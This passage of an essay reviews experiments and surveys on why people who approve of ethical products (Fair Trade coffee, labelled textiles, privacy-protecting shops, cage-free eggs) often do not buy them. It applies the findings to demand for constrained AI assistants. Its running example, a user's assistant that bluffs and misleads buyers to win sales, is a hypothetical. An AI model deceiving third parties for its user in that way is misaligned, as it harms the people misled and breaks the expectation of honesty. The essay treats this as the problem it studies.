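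For the French roast, the estimate was 0.28, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.55 to 2.12. The extra dollar could therefore have changed sales by anything from a 13% fall to an 18% rise. Even a 13% fall would be much smaller than usual for such a price increase, but the comparison may make the label look slightly more effective than it was. The benchmark comes from temporary price cuts, when some customers stock up and so appear more sensitive to price than they are.

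Two groups of customers in the same shops reacted very differently to the same label and the same extra dollar. One possible reason is that the increase took the French roast from an average price to one of the highest, while the blend was no longer among the cheapest. People who choose the cheapest coffee may watch prices more closely. Income doesn't obviously explain the difference, since a comparison of stores in richer and poorer areas was inconclusive.

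Hainmueller and colleagues cite a 2006 survey in which over 75% of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound more for Fair Trade coffee, and more than half said they would pay at least an extra dollar. When the stores charged the extra dollar, they kept nearly all their sales of one coffee and about 70% of their sales of the other. The survey answers therefore don't look absurd for people who were already buying Fair Trade coffee. But the survey covered coffee buyers in general, and Fair Trade had only a little over 3% of the American retail coffee market.

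The 3% is a poor measure of the gap because it depends on what shops stock and charge as well as on what customers want. Most of the largest American coffee retailers charged no premium for Fair Trade at the time, so buying it rarely showed that a customer would pay more, and some people who would have paid more may never have come across it. American sales of Fair Trade goods can be cited as evidence of either demand or a gap, since they grew by close to 40% a year between 1999 and 2008 but still came to less than $5 per person in 2011.

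### Towels, candles and socks

Hiscox and Smyth's 2005 experiment is more favourable to ethical goods, but weaker as evidence. It took place at ABC Carpet and Home, an expensive Manhattan furnishings store with a reputation for supporting social causes. The store sold two comparable brands of candles and two of towels. Hiscox and Smyth placed a "Fair and Square" sign beside one brand of each, with a statement that its makers worked in safe conditions, free of discrimination. After four weeks they raised the price of the labelled brands by 10%, and four weeks later to 20% above the original.

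Sales of the labelled brands rose by about 10% with the sign alone, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Sales rose by more when the sign was combined with a higher price. Revenue from the labelled candles was 16% higher at the first mark-up and 26% higher at the second, while revenue from the labelled towels was 34% higher at the first and 32% higher at the second.

Part of that increase comes from the higher price. If candles cost 20% more and revenue rises by 26%, the store has sold only 5% more candles. The same calculation gives about 5% more candles at the 10% mark-up, and 22% and 10% more towels at the two mark-ups, if customers bought the same mix of items as before. Any increase is still remarkable, because raising a price by a fifth normally reduces the number sold.

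Hiscox and Smyth offer two explanations. Shoppers may have found the claim about working conditions more credible when the product cost more, or they may have taken the higher price as a sign of quality. The experiment couldn't separate the two because the store did not raise the price of any unlabelled brand. The experiment also had no placebo sign, so an equally attractive notice about something else might have worked just as well.

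The sums were also small enough that a few large orders could have changed the results noticeably. Before the experiment, the labelled candles brought in about $162 a week, less than the price of five of the largest ones. Weekly sales of the labelled towels fell from $609 before the experiment to $481 in the last four weeks with the sign, while those of the rival towels fell from $1,516 to $559. The estimated increase for the labelled towels is relative to the season and the trend in earlier sales.

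All four brands had assured the store that they met the standards on the sign. Customers who switched to the labelled brand therefore did not improve anyone's working conditions, and the unlabelled brand lost sales despite being just as ethical. A company may get no benefit from an ethical feature that customers cannot see.

Hiscox and Smyth also describe an earlier experiment by Kimeldorf and colleagues, who sold two groups of identical athletic socks in a Michigan department store, one with a label about good working conditions. 43% of customers bought the labelled socks when both groups cost the same, and about 25% did when the labelled socks cost more.

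These results don't establish that a quarter of customers will pay more for better working conditions. If a quarter would, and everyone else picked at random, the labelled socks should have attracted more than 60% of customers at equal prices, made up of that quarter and half of the rest. They actually attracted 43%, which suggests that some of the people who paid extra had not noticed the price, or that something about the labelled display put customers off.

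Ordinary sales records also show signs of real demand. Hainmueller and colleagues cite a study which found that canned tuna gained market share in the United States after the "dolphin-safe" label appeared in 1990. Another study found that eBay items sold for more when the seller gave part of the price to charity, and that the premium grew with the donation. These records are less conclusive than the coffee experiments because they also reflect sellers' decisions about prices and stock.

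### Clothing and leather bags

Most recent research on clothing studies hypothetical purchases. Ravi and Teitelbaum ran three *conjoint experiments* with 2,014 American consumers. They inferred how much consumers valued each feature from their choices between imaginary products, as Zou did in the survey of AI users.

The respondents were willing to pay extra for several labour labels, especially a guarantee that a garment did not come from a sweatshop. As garments became more expensive, this willingness fell quickly for most labels. It shrank considerably for a living wage and workers' union rights but held up for clothes made without child exploitation. Reports that a company had attacked unions or failed to pay a living wage provoked strong reactions, while positive information on the same subjects had less effect.

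None of these people bought a garment, so the size of the premiums deserves some scepticism. The fall in support as prices rose is easier to believe, because respondents could have kept claiming to support union rights at any price without spending any money.

Cascavilla, Caferra and colleagues combined a hypothetical survey with real incentives in *Experimental evidence on consumers' willingness to pay in the sustainable fashion industry*. They studied small leather bags from an Italian social enterprise that trains and employs asylum seekers. One bag used leather scraps from mainstream fashion companies. Another used a new material made by shredding the scraps left over from the first, a form of "circular" production, in which waste goes back into new products.

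The survey asked 191 people, representative of Italy's working-age population, about their intention to buy such bags. A separate laboratory stage then measured willingness to pay with a *multiple price list*, in which participants say whether they would buy at each of several prices. These decisions had real consequences, such as paying for and receiving a bag.

Stronger purchase intentions went with higher willingness to pay, but they did not fully explain what people would pay for the most circular bag, because its perceived quality and production cost also mattered. Cascavilla and colleagues found that people were generally willing to pay less for bags made of recycled material, whatever the bags looked like, and concluded that the market consists mainly of people with strong environmental views. Yet they cite research in which 66% of people worldwide said they would pay a premium for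 environmentally friendly products. Intention questions may therefore be better for identifying the keenest customers than for predicting how many people will buy.

### Privacy in online shops

Of the goods researchers have tested with real choices, privacy is the most similar to an ethical feature of an AI product. Companies offer both on a screen, and customers find both hard to inspect. Privacy also benefits the buyer, so if selfishness fully explained the gap between approval and purchases, people would act on their concern for their own privacy more reliably than on their concern for coffee farmers.

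In *Unwillingness to pay for privacy*, Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch (2010) invited 225 students in Berlin to buy a DVD from one of two online shops. The purchases were real, and anyone who bought received a €7 subsidy. Both shops offered the same films and required the customer's name, postal address and email address. One also required a date of birth and monthly income, while the other required a year of birth and a favourite colour. Participants had the two order forms side by side, so they could easily compare them.

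For 42 of the 74 students who bought a DVD, the more intrusive shop was €1 cheaper, and 39 of them bought from it. The other 32 faced equal prices. Only 17 of them chose the less intrusive shop, while 15 gave the more intrusive one their income and date of birth. In a questionnaire afterwards, 75% of all participants said they had a very strong interest in data protection. Of the 15 who chose the more intrusive shop at equal prices, 13 rated its privacy practices, and all 13 were dissatisfied.

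The students could easily have protected themselves by lying about their income, but the incomes they gave were plausible, and only one student left the question blank. Beresford and colleagues conclude that either people's stated dissatisfaction reveals nothing about what they want, or their choices do not reveal it.

The equal-price result is more surprising but less certain. Only 17 of 32 buyers chose the private shop, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 69%. Both shops also required a name and address, so the students may have thought that giving one more fact hardly mattered. The effect of the one-euro price difference is much clearer, since it reduced the private shop's share from 53% to 7%.

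A larger experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that even smaller things can outweigh a concern for privacy. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, which first appeared in 2017, Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026) studied thousands of students choosing a digital wallet. The wallets were listed in random order, yet the order affected which one students adopted, often against their stated privacy preferences. Reassuring but irrelevant information also made students more willing to give up private data, and explaining the privacy trade-offs more fully did not help.

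Athey and colleagues also found that small incentives sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy. Of these privacy results, this one most resembles the case of Dana's honest assistant, because the student got the reward while the friends lost some privacy. The ordering effect is also relevant to Dana, since the effort of looking further down a list seems to have changed some people's choices.

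Tsai, Egelman and colleagues (2011), in *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior*, obtained a more encouraging result when participants shopped through a search engine that displayed a privacy rating for each retailer. One of the DVD experimenters, comparing the two studies on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, noted that Tsai and colleagues found people willing to spend about $0.60 more at a privacy-friendly retailer. This held for both sensitive and ordinary products; the journal publisher's announcement, INFORMS's *Online Consumers Willing to Pay Premium for Net Privacy* (2011), mentions sex toys and batteries. But the effect required a prominent, colour-enhanced rating with up to four stars.

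The two experiments contradict each other less than their titles suggest. The one-euro discount on the DVD was worth about $1.40 in 2009, so someone who valued privacy at $0.60 would sensibly have taken it. That can't explain why so many students chose the intrusive shop at equal prices, but the ratings might. Customers can see which shop is better from a row of stars, whereas they have to notice and interpret a question about income on a form.

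Other people value particular pieces of information more highly. Threatpost (2012) reported on a laboratory experiment in which 29% of buyers were willing to pay extra to avoid revealing their mobile phone number. All these amounts are far below the $11.20 a month that Zou's respondents would hypothetically pay to keep human reviewers out of their conversations with an AI assistant. The gap is a reason to doubt the larger figure but not to dismiss it, because a month of private conversations may well be worth more to someone than their date of birth.

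### Why there is no single conversion rate

The table sets the observed choices beside the nearest available measure of stated support.

| Good | Stated support | Observed behaviour | Price difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Trade coffee (Hainmueller and colleagues) | Over 75% of US coffee buyers would pay at least 50 cents a pound more | Label raised sales by about 10% | None |
| Fair Trade French roast | As above | Sales held steady | $1 a pound (8%) |
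| Fair Trade blend | As above | Sales fell by about 30% | $1 a pound (9%) |
| Towels and candles (Hiscox and Smyth) | 76% would pay $25 for a $20 sweatshop-free garment | Sign raised takings by about 10%, too imprecise to rule out no effect | None |
| Towels and candles | As above | Takings rose by 16% to 34% | 10% to 20% |
| Socks with a labour label | As above | 43% bought the labelled pair | None |
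| Socks with a labour label | As above | About 25% bought the labelled pair | Labelled pair cost more |
| DVDs from a less intrusive shop (Beresford and colleagues) | 75% had a very strong interest in data protection | 17 of 32 buyers chose it | None |
| DVDs from a less intrusive shop | As above | 3 of 42 buyers chose it | €1 |
| Goods from shops with good privacy ratings (Tsai and colleagues) | Most people claim to be very concerned about privacy | Participants were willing to pay more | About $0.60 |

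Dividing the third column by the second does not give a rate that can be applied to AI. The DVD experiment shows why, and it is the only one in the table with percentages for both the attitudes and the choices of the same group of people. Dividing the private shop's share of buyers by the 75% who professed a very strong interest in privacy gives a "conversion rate" of about 71% at equal prices and about 10% with a €1 difference, although concern for privacy was much the same in both cases. Even the 71% is too high, because about half of a completely indifferent group would have picked the private shop by chance.

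The condition for Dana's purchase explains the pattern. Let $\Delta$ be the extra price of the ethical product, $g$ whatever else the buyer gives up, and $w$ what the ethical feature is worth to that buyer. If a share $v$ of those who approve notice the feature and believe in it, the share of approvers who buy because of it is

$$c = v \times \Pr(w \ge \Delta + g),$$

where the probability is the proportion of those $v$ people who value the feature highly enough. Someone can approve of a feature with a $w$ of five cents or of fifty dollars, and an approval question does not distinguish between them. The conversion rate $c$ therefore changes with the price and the convenience of the product, and with how visible the feature is. The star ratings probably increased $v$, while the €1 discount at the intrusive shop increased $\Delta$.

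The rows also measure different things. The coffee figures are changes in sales, the sock figures are shares of customers, and the towel figures are changes in revenue. For all three products, the people polled were not the buyers studied and lived in other places, and the poll used for towels and socks was about garments in general. Some polls measured whether people would pay a specific amount, and others only whether they cared.

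The second premise of the argument is still right about the direction, since far more people express support for ethical goods than choose them when the alternative is clearly cheaper. But the experiments don't support the stronger claim that this approval has no effect on purchases. At equal prices, a credible label attracted customers to the coffee, and one group of coffee buyers kept buying it when the price rose by 8%.

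The mark-ups in the coffee, towel and candle experiments were at most 20%. Dana's honest assistant would cost her $7 a month in price and lost income, or 35% of the $20 she pays for its rival. Constraints that cost the user almost nothing are much closer to the conditions in which ethical goods have sold well.

### Where "65% say, 26% do" comes from

Many discussions of the gap quote a single rate: 65% of people say they want to buy sustainable brands, and about 26% do. Greenbook, a site for market researchers, repeats it from a 2019 *Harvard Business Review* article by Katherine White, David Hardisty and Rishad Habib. Sriyabhand (2021) reviewed the article under its original title, *The Elusive Green Consumer*.

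White and her co-authors attribute both numbers to "one recent survey". A survey can record what people say they bought, but not what they actually bought, so the 26% is probably self-reported too. If so, the gap is between two survey answers, like the gap in the car surveys. The real figure could be lower than 26% if people exaggerate how ethically they shop, or higher if they buy from brands without knowing about their sustainability campaigns.

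The wording is also vague. The 65% said they wanted to buy "purpose-driven brands that advocate sustainability", and respondents could have had quite different companies in mind. The sentence doesn't specify a product, a price, or how often someone must buy such brands to count among the 26%. These figures therefore can't show that 40% of approvers (26 divided by 65) will buy any given ethical product.

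Sustainable Brands' *Shoppers Want to 'Do Good,' But Brands Are Missing the Mark* reports newer figures from a survey of over 3,000 American and Canadian consumers. Nearly 76% claimed they wanted to support sustainable brands, while "conscious consumerism" accounted for 38% of purchases. The first figure is a share of people and the second is a share of purchases, so they don't show how those purchases were spread among shoppers. If everyone bought the same amount, half of the 76% might be buying only sustainable brands, or all of them might be doing half their shopping that way. In the first case, a company selling an ethical product would have loyal customers, and in the second it would have to compete for every sale.

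## Why people approve of a product and do not buy it

Sales figures don't show why someone praises an ethical product and buys its rival. Dana, who approved of the honest assistant but subscribed to the one that bluffs, may have exaggerated how much she cares about honesty. She may care but think that one furniture seller's choice makes no difference, or value honesty at less than the $7 a month it would cost her. Perhaps she avoided finding out what her assistant tells buyers, had no way to find out, or never got round to comparing assistants.

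Psychologists and economists have tested all of these explanations, mostly with everyday goods or small sums of money. A forecast depends on which explanation is right. A company could win Dana over by providing information if she lacked it, but not if she never cared much about honesty.

### Wanting to look good

People who answer surveys often want to make a good impression. Researchers call the resulting error *social desirability bias*, and they measure it by comparing direct answers with answers that nobody can trace to one person. In a *list experiment*, one group reads several harmless statements and reports only how many are true of them, not which ones. A second group does the same with one sensitive statement added to the list. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.3, the sensitive statement is true of about 30% of people.

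*Identifying bias in self-reported pro-environmental behavior* (2023) describes a test of this kind, in which 385 people reported what they did to prevent littering. Those who filled in a standard questionnaire reported more good behaviour than those who answered covertly, by about half a standard deviation. The exaggeration seemed to come from participants who identified more strongly as environmentalists.

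*Social Desirability in Environmental Psychology Research* (2020) found much less bias when it pooled 29 papers that had measured people's general tendency to give answers that make them look good. This tendency correlated at only 0.06 to 0.11 with the environmental attitudes, intentions and behaviour people reported, so it explained little more than 1% of the differences between them. But a correlation measures only differences between people. If everyone exaggerated by the same amount, the correlation would be zero and the average answer would still be too high.

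People can also exaggerate how much they would pay. *Bridging the gap between laboratory experiments and naturally occurring markets* (Lusk and Norwood, 2009) compared what people said they would pay with what they thought others would pay. For some goods with a moral side, people said they would pay more than twice what they thought others would. Demand for familiar goods of this kind was higher in the laboratory than in the field, but demand for an unfamiliar good with little moral content was lower.

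Some people hide the uses of AI that an ethical constraint would block. Nguyen and Goto, in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, ran a list experiment with Vietnamese undergraduates and found almost three times as much AI-assisted cheating as the students admitted when asked directly. *Underreporting of AI use* reports a survey of 338 university students about their own and their peers' use of AI. Alex Imas, one of the researchers, said in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* that about 60% admitted using AI themselves, but the students' estimate for their peers was almost 90%. KQED pointed out that students may be overestimating their peers' use as well as underreporting their own. The list experiment avoids that problem because it doesn't rely on guesses about other people.

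If this explanation is right, surveys will overstate demand for an assistant that refuses to help its user cheat and understate demand for one that helps. The error should be smaller for a constraint such as privacy protection, because few people are ashamed of wanting less privacy.

### One buyer among many

If Dana pays to switch to the honest assistant, a few of her buyers get fairer prices, but the online furniture market stays about as honest as before. She could value honesty in the market highly and still decide that her own contribution to it isn't worth the price.

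As before, a shopper buys an ethical product only if $w$, here the value they put on the good done by one purchase, is at least its extra price $\Delta$. A rule that made $N$ people buy it, the shopper included, would do $N$ times as much good for the same personal payment. The shopper should therefore support the rule if

$$Nw \ge \Delta.$$

If $\Delta$ is $1 and $w$ is five cents, the shopper won't buy the product when acting alone. A rule covering five people would do only 25 cents' worth of good, which still doesn't justify paying the dollar, but a rule covering 50 people would do $2.50 worth, which does. Someone who also cared about what the rule cost everyone else would be harder to persuade.

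Sharing a decision can also make people more selfish for a reason unrelated to this arithmetic. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Xi Jason Kuang tested this in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2006), an experiment described in Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006). A person deciding alone could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5, and most chose the fair split. In another version, two people decided together, and the unfair split went ahead only if both chose it. People were then much more likely to choose selfishly.

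Either of the two could still have guaranteed the stranger $5, so each had more influence than a shopper has in a large market. But they were no longer solely responsible for an unfair result. A real shopper has both excuses, because they have very little influence and share the blame with many other people.

Timothy Devinney, Pat Auger and Giana Eckhardt heard similar excuses when they interviewed 120 consumers in eight countries for their book *The Myth of the Ethical Consumer* (summarised in their strategy+business article *Values vs. Value*). The interviewees knew a lot about labour conditions and pollution and agreed that good practices mattered to society. But they often said responsibility lay with the government, the companies or the system as a whole. A typical answer was "I cannot do anything, so why bother thinking about it?"

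On this account, many people would support a law requiring every assistant to be honest, but very few would individually pay for a subscription to an honest one. The gap between support and willingness to pay would be widest for limits on the supplier's conduct.

### Ethics against price and quality

A customer can sincerely value an ethical feature but value other things more. Devinney and colleagues asked people to choose between a product that worked well but had a poor ethical record and one that worked badly but had a good record. People overwhelmingly chose the one that worked well, even though choosing the ethical product would have cost them nothing. This makes the result more convincing than a low purchase intention alone. Participants also knew about the ethical difference, so ignorance can't explain their choice.

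Even in surveys, people are often willing to pay only small amounts for privacy. Daniel Solove's *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021) describes a survey in which Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler asked people about Gmail, which at the time scanned the content of its users' emails. The average respondent rated the scanning 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness, but only about 35% were willing to pay for a version without it. Half of those would pay no more than $15 a year, and 3% of all respondents would pay more than $120 a year. These amounts are another reason to doubt the figure from Zou's survey of $11.20 a month for keeping human reviewers out, although a human reader may well bother people more than a scanning program.

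People also differ widely in how much they will pay for an ethical product, which an average does not show. *Consumer Beliefs, Knowledge, and Willingness-to-Pay for Sustainability-Related Poultry Production Practices* (Lusk, 2018) used a simulated shopping task with over 2,000 American egg buyers and found that their willingness to pay for cage-free eggs varied widely. An ethical product can therefore stay on the market by selling to a keen minority, even if most customers do not buy it.

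For AI, this means sales will depend more on how much a constraint reduces usefulness than on how warmly people approve of it. An assistant that once a year refuses to write a threatening letter can keep almost all of its customers, but it will probably lose them if it is noticeably worse at the job they bought it for, even if nearly everybody admires its principles.

### Avoiding awkward facts

Customers can also avoid the conflict between ethics and self-interest by not finding out about it. Dana, Weber and Kuang tested this with another version of their experiment. The decision-maker again chose between $6 and $5, but a coin flip had determined whether the $6 option left the stranger with $1 or $5. The decision-maker could click a button to find out which, for free.

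When people could see the consequences of their choice, 74% gave up a dollar to help a stranger. When they could stay ignorant, only 37% of those whose interests conflicted with the stranger's made the generous choice. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, report that 44% of the participants never clicked the button that would have shown them the consequences.

Larson and Capra (2009) tested whether people stayed ignorant just to avoid the effort of clicking. They replaced the button with two folders, one that revealed the stranger's payment and one that didn't, so that both choices took the same effort. They also made sure that even the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. About half of the decision-makers still chose not to know, and the generous share fell from 78% to 22%. Only 27 people made decisions, so the size of the fall is very uncertain.

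The effect is smaller across many experiments. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined results from 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided information about how their choice affected others. When people could avoid this information, altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when they were given it. Grossman and Hua found that the share who chose not to know ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 studies and fell sharply when the information appeared by default.

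Protecting their self-image is only a small part of why people avoid such facts, though many researchers have assumed it is the reason. In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2021) added a condition in which the decision-maker's payment went to another participant. People in that condition could not gain from a selfish choice, so they did not need ignorance as an excuse, but many still avoided the information. By comparing the conditions, Exley and Kessler estimated that self-image concerns accounted for at most 19% to 34% of the avoidance. The rest might come from laziness, inattention, confusion or a reluctance to choose between two people.

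*Willful ignorance*, the dissertation behind a 2005 paper by Ehrich and Irwin, reports three studies of consumer goods that compared which facts consumers asked for with which facts they used when they had them. Some consumers did not ask about ethical features that would have affected their choice. Those who cared most about an issue were especially likely to avoid information about it, apparently because they didn't want to get angry. Such people would look indifferent in a record of their clicks.

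AI makes this kind of ignorance easy. Dana may never read the messages her assistant sends to buyers, and if it bluffs whenever that helps a sale, she doesn't have to tell it to lie. If customers have to look for the page where a company explains its assistant's conduct, probably few of them will see it. A notice that appears before every misleading message would be much harder to ignore.

### Missing or unbelievable information

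Other customers want to know more but can't find the information. Privacy researchers disagree about how much this lack of information matters. Some compare people who give up personal data for a small reward to dieters who give in to cake. Others think people can't judge the risk well because they don't know what a company will do with their data.

Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, tried to separate temptation from uncertainty. In the experiment, 357 Americans chose between a $7 Starbucks voucher that required them to let their name and favourite drink be published on a promotional website, and a $5 voucher that kept that information private. They could decide at once or wait a week for an email with details of the website. The vouchers arrived on the same day either way.

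People who expect to be tempted should be willing to pay to lock in the private voucher early, while people who lack information should be willing to pay to wait. In one group, waiting reduced the value of either voucher by $1, and 17 of 118 people still waited. In another, deciding early cost $1, and 12 of 120 people still locked in the private voucher. These results only slightly favor lack of information over temptation as the explanation.

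Cofone relies more on comparing these groups with a third, in which neither option cost extra and 22% waited. That share fell only to 14% when waiting cost a dollar, but rose to 61% when deciding early cost a dollar. Cofone concludes that people value keeping their options open and that uncertainty drives most of their apparently inconsistent behaviour.

The result is not conclusive. The rise to 61% may show only that many people will answer an email for a dollar. The experiment could also miss people who give in to temptation without expecting to, because they too would have no reason to lock in their choice. And participants had little to learn about a website that only listed names and drinks.

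The uncertainty is greater when the subject is more complicated than a list of drinks. Devinney and colleagues note that shoppers often don't know what counts as a good labour practice, or how much difference one ethical purchase would make. Shoppers also have little reason to trust the verification of ethical claims, which companies often do themselves. More information doesn't help much if shoppers can't judge it or don't believe it.

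Such doubts should be even stronger for AI, because the drawbacks of a constraint are often easier to see than its benefits. Customers notice when an assistant refuses a request but not when it avoids lying to someone else, and a company can easily claim that its product is honest. If missing information is a large part of the problem, independent tests that customers trust should increase sales of constrained assistants even if people's values stay the same.

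### Habit and effort

Cofone's experiment also contains evidence about effort, though it was not designed to test this. When deciding early cost a dollar, 35 of the 120 people immediately took the $6 voucher that published their name. If they had answered an email a week later, they could have had a $7 voucher that also published their name and arrived on the same day as the $6 one. Some may have expected to miss the email, but it seems that almost three in ten would give up a dollar to be done with the decision.

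The same reluctance keeps people from protecting their data. Solove cites a survey in which only 0.5% of bank customers had used their right to opt out of data sharing, and a study in which most users of social networks never changed their privacy settings. Athey and colleagues concluded from the digital wallet experiment that consumers quickly abandon protective technology when it takes extra effort or works less smoothly. These results don't show how much people would value the same protection if they got it automatically.

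The effort of switching can keep people with a constrained assistant as well as a self-serving one. Someone who has spent a year teaching a constrained assistant their preferences will tend to stay with it. Out of habit, people tend to stick with whichever product they used first or got with their phone. A company could therefore add or remove a constraint without losing many customers, at least for a while, because most would neither check nor leave.

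### Citizens, consumers and caged hens

All of these explanations attribute the gap to an error, either in the survey or in the shop. Some philosophers and economists think a person's survey answer and purchase can both be right, because people answer different questions in different roles.

In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), the philosopher Mark Sagoff describes asking a class of students about a plan to build a ski resort in a Californian wilderness. Many said they would enjoy skiing there, and hardly any wanted to visit the place as it was. Yet almost all of them thought that building the resort would be wrong. Sagoff argued that as consumers they were thinking about what they would enjoy, and as citizens they were judging what the country should do. Adding up what they would pay for ski passes wouldn't settle what the country should do.

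The economist Amartya Sen drew a related distinction between *sympathy* and *commitment* in *Rational Fools* (1977). A person acts from sympathy when another's suffering makes them feel worse and they want it to stop. They act from commitment when they do what they think is right even though another option would leave them better off. Because people sometimes act from commitment, an economist can't infer what benefits them from what they choose. Shoppers don't have to be selfish, and the French roast drinkers who paid an extra dollar may have acted from commitment, as voters do.

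Eggs are a well-known test. In 2008, 63% of California voters approved Proposition 2, which banned small cages for egg-laying hens. Lusk's *Why don't people vote like they shop?* notes that 90% to 95% of the eggs Californians bought at the time came from such cages. Bovay and Sumner (2013) report that all specialty eggs, including cage-free ones, made up 3.8% of the national market in early 2010. They also cite an estimate that cage-free white eggs cost a dollar a dozen more than ordinary ones, a 56% premium. NC State (2022) cites retail scanner data in which cage-free eggs made up 14% of California's consumption.

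Economists call this difference the *vote–buy gap*. Social desirability is unlikely to explain it, because people vote in secret. Nor did it depend on vegans, who could vote for the ban without giving anything up, since 94% of American households buy eggs, according to WATTAgNet's *Do voters know the increased cost of cage-free eggs?* Cage-free eggs would have cost each person only about $25 more a year, based on NC State's figure for average consumption of about 300 eggs a year. Many supporters of the ban were evidently unwilling to pay that voluntarily.

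The ballot result alone doesn't prove that the same people voted one way and shopped another. Proposition 2 regulated egg production in the state but not egg sales, so a voter could have hoped to keep buying cheap eggs from elsewhere. (Proposition 12, approved in 2018, bans the sale of such eggs.) *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk and colleagues, 2019) therefore tested this in a laboratory, with real food and real money.

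Participants could buy a cookie made with eggs from caged hens, a more expensive one made with cage-free eggs, a snack without animal products, or nothing. They then voted on whether to ban the caged-egg cookie for everyone in their group. If the ban passed, they chose again from what was left. In the basic version of the experiment, about 80% of those who had picked the caged-egg cookie voted to ban it.

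The experiment also tested some possible causes. One was ignorance, since shoppers might buy caged eggs without realising it. Lusk's *Why don't we vote like we shop?* reports that even when participants had clear information about the eggs in each cookie, the share who voted for the ban was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the share of purchased snacks made with cage-free eggs. Paul and colleagues found "qualified support" for ignorance as a cause, but Paul's thesis on the experiment, *Experiment on the Divergence in Consumer and Voting Behavior*, reports no strong support for any of the explanations tested.

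The researchers also tested groups of about five and about fifty members. If people support a ban because it does much more good than one purchase, as in the condition $Nw \ge \Delta$, the gap should be wider in the larger groups. It should also be wider there if people vote to express an opinion, because one vote is less likely to decide the result in a large group. If everyone else voted at random, that chance would be about 38% in a group of five and about 11% in a group of fifty. The gap was wider in the small groups, which counts against both theories.

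This result doesn't rule out free-riding. Fifty people buying cookies affect very few hens, whereas an election covers millions of shoppers, and participants may not have seen much difference between five cookies and fifty. But the experiment shows that many people will vote for a ban even when it would have little effect and their own vote could change the result.

After the bans left only the more expensive cookie available, between 22% and 43% of those who had previously bought a cookie bought nothing, depending on the version of the experiment. This counts against the view that people will happily pay more as long as everyone has to. If votes in the 43% group split as they did in the basic version, about half of those who dropped out must have voted for the ban themselves. They may have sincerely preferred a world without caged eggs while also preferring no cookie to an expensive one.

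With the other explanations weakened, Lusk and the other researchers were left with the explanation that people have more public-spirited preferences when they vote than when they shop. They admitted that this is "perhaps not intellectually satisfying". It nearly restates the result, and it became more plausible only because other theories failed. A better test would be to remind shoppers of their role as citizens just before they choose a cookie and see whether they choose differently.

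If Sagoff's distinction applies to AI, polls in which large majorities want stricter rules predict subscriptions poorly but may predict votes well. Someone who supports a ban on deceptive assistants but uses one every day would be behaving like most of the cookie buyers.

### What purchases reveal

Devinney and colleagues think the ethical consumer exists largely in survey answers. People exaggerate how much ethics matters to them, and few researchers check what people report about their own shopping. Most ethical products have remained niche. Devinney and colleagues also found little difference in gender, income, education or nationality between people who consider ethics when they shop and those who don't, so a company can't easily use these traits to find a large group of ethical customers.

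Devinney and colleagues' own evidence comes mainly from experimental polls and interviews about imagined purchases, which don't show what people buy either. Small market shares also depend on price and availability, as the Fair Trade figures showed. In *Understanding the Ethical Consumer* (2010), they make a milder claim than the title of their book suggests. They write that people do consider the social side of products, but "selectively and rationally in the context" of the purchase.

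Solove also stresses context but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about privacy. He argues that a choice in a shop shows only that a person preferred one option to another at a particular time, with particular data and a particular recipient. A shopper who gives a retailer their address for a dollar would not sell it to a stalker for the same price. The students in the DVD experiment gave their incomes to shops that had to follow European privacy law, so they may have thought the risk was low. If so, their choice reveals little about how much they value privacy in general. People can also value privacy for society while wanting little of it for themselves.

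Other evidence supports Solove. Martin (2020), in *Breaking the Privacy Paradox*, found that people still have strong privacy expectations after disclosing information, so disclosure doesn't mean they have stopped caring what happens to it. Cofone cites an experiment by Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein in which people demanded more than five times as much money to make their information public as they would pay to keep it private. The usual ratio for other goods is about three. In the same research, participants could choose a $10 gift card or a $12 card that offered less privacy. When the $10 card was listed first, 58% chose the $12 card, and when the $12 card was listed first, 73% did. Since the order of the list changed people's choices that much, a single purchase can hardly reveal a fixed value for privacy.

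If choices are so specific that they reveal nothing general, as Solove argues, then general attitudes are also a poor guide to specific choices, which are what a company needs to predict. To forecast how many people will subscribe to an honest assistant at $22 a month, it is more useful to know what they chose in a similar situation than what they believe about honesty. Devinney and colleagues are therefore the better guides to sales. But Solove is right that purchases can't show whether the public would be content with dishonest assistants, or whether a law against them would go against people's wishes.

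### Weak, collective and blocked preferences

The explanations fall into three groups. Customers may not want the ethical feature very much, they may want everyone to have it, or they may want it but something prevents them from buying it.

| Explanation | What a missing sale means | What would increase demand for constrained AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting to look good | Weak preference, which the survey exaggerated | Little except a lower price |
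| Price and quality | Weak preference compared with other features | Constraints that cost the user less |
| One buyer among many | A wish for collective action | A rule or agreement that covers everyone |
| Separate roles as citizen and consumer | A wish for collective action | A law, though some users may then give up the product |
| Missing or unbelievable information | Blocked preference | Tests and labels that customers trust |
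| Habit and effort | Blocked preference | Constraints that are on from the start |
| Avoiding awkward facts | Weak in some people, blocked in others | Facts that appear without anyone asking for them |

Chosen ignorance is the hardest to classify as either a weak or a blocked preference. People who avoid the facts so they can be selfish with a clear conscience have a weak preference, while those who are inattentive or confused have a blocked one. Exley and Kessler's results suggest that inattention and confusion account for most of the avoidance in the laboratory. The consumers who avoided upsetting facts because they cared so much don't fit either description well.

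The evidence for weak preference is strongest when the ethical product works less well. This case also matters most for AI because, to the user, a refusal to cheat or bluff is a loss of function. Blocked preferences probably matter more for privacy and other constraints that protect the user, because many people don't know what their assistant does and few change its settings.

The three groups also affect the argument from approval to adoption differently. If people's preferences are weak, that directly supports the argument's conclusion, since nothing is holding demand back. If their preferences are blocked, the conclusion depends on how companies design and describe their products. If people want collective action, self-serving AI benefits in the market until someone acts on that wish, but a law also becomes more likely, and the argument assumes that no law intervenes.

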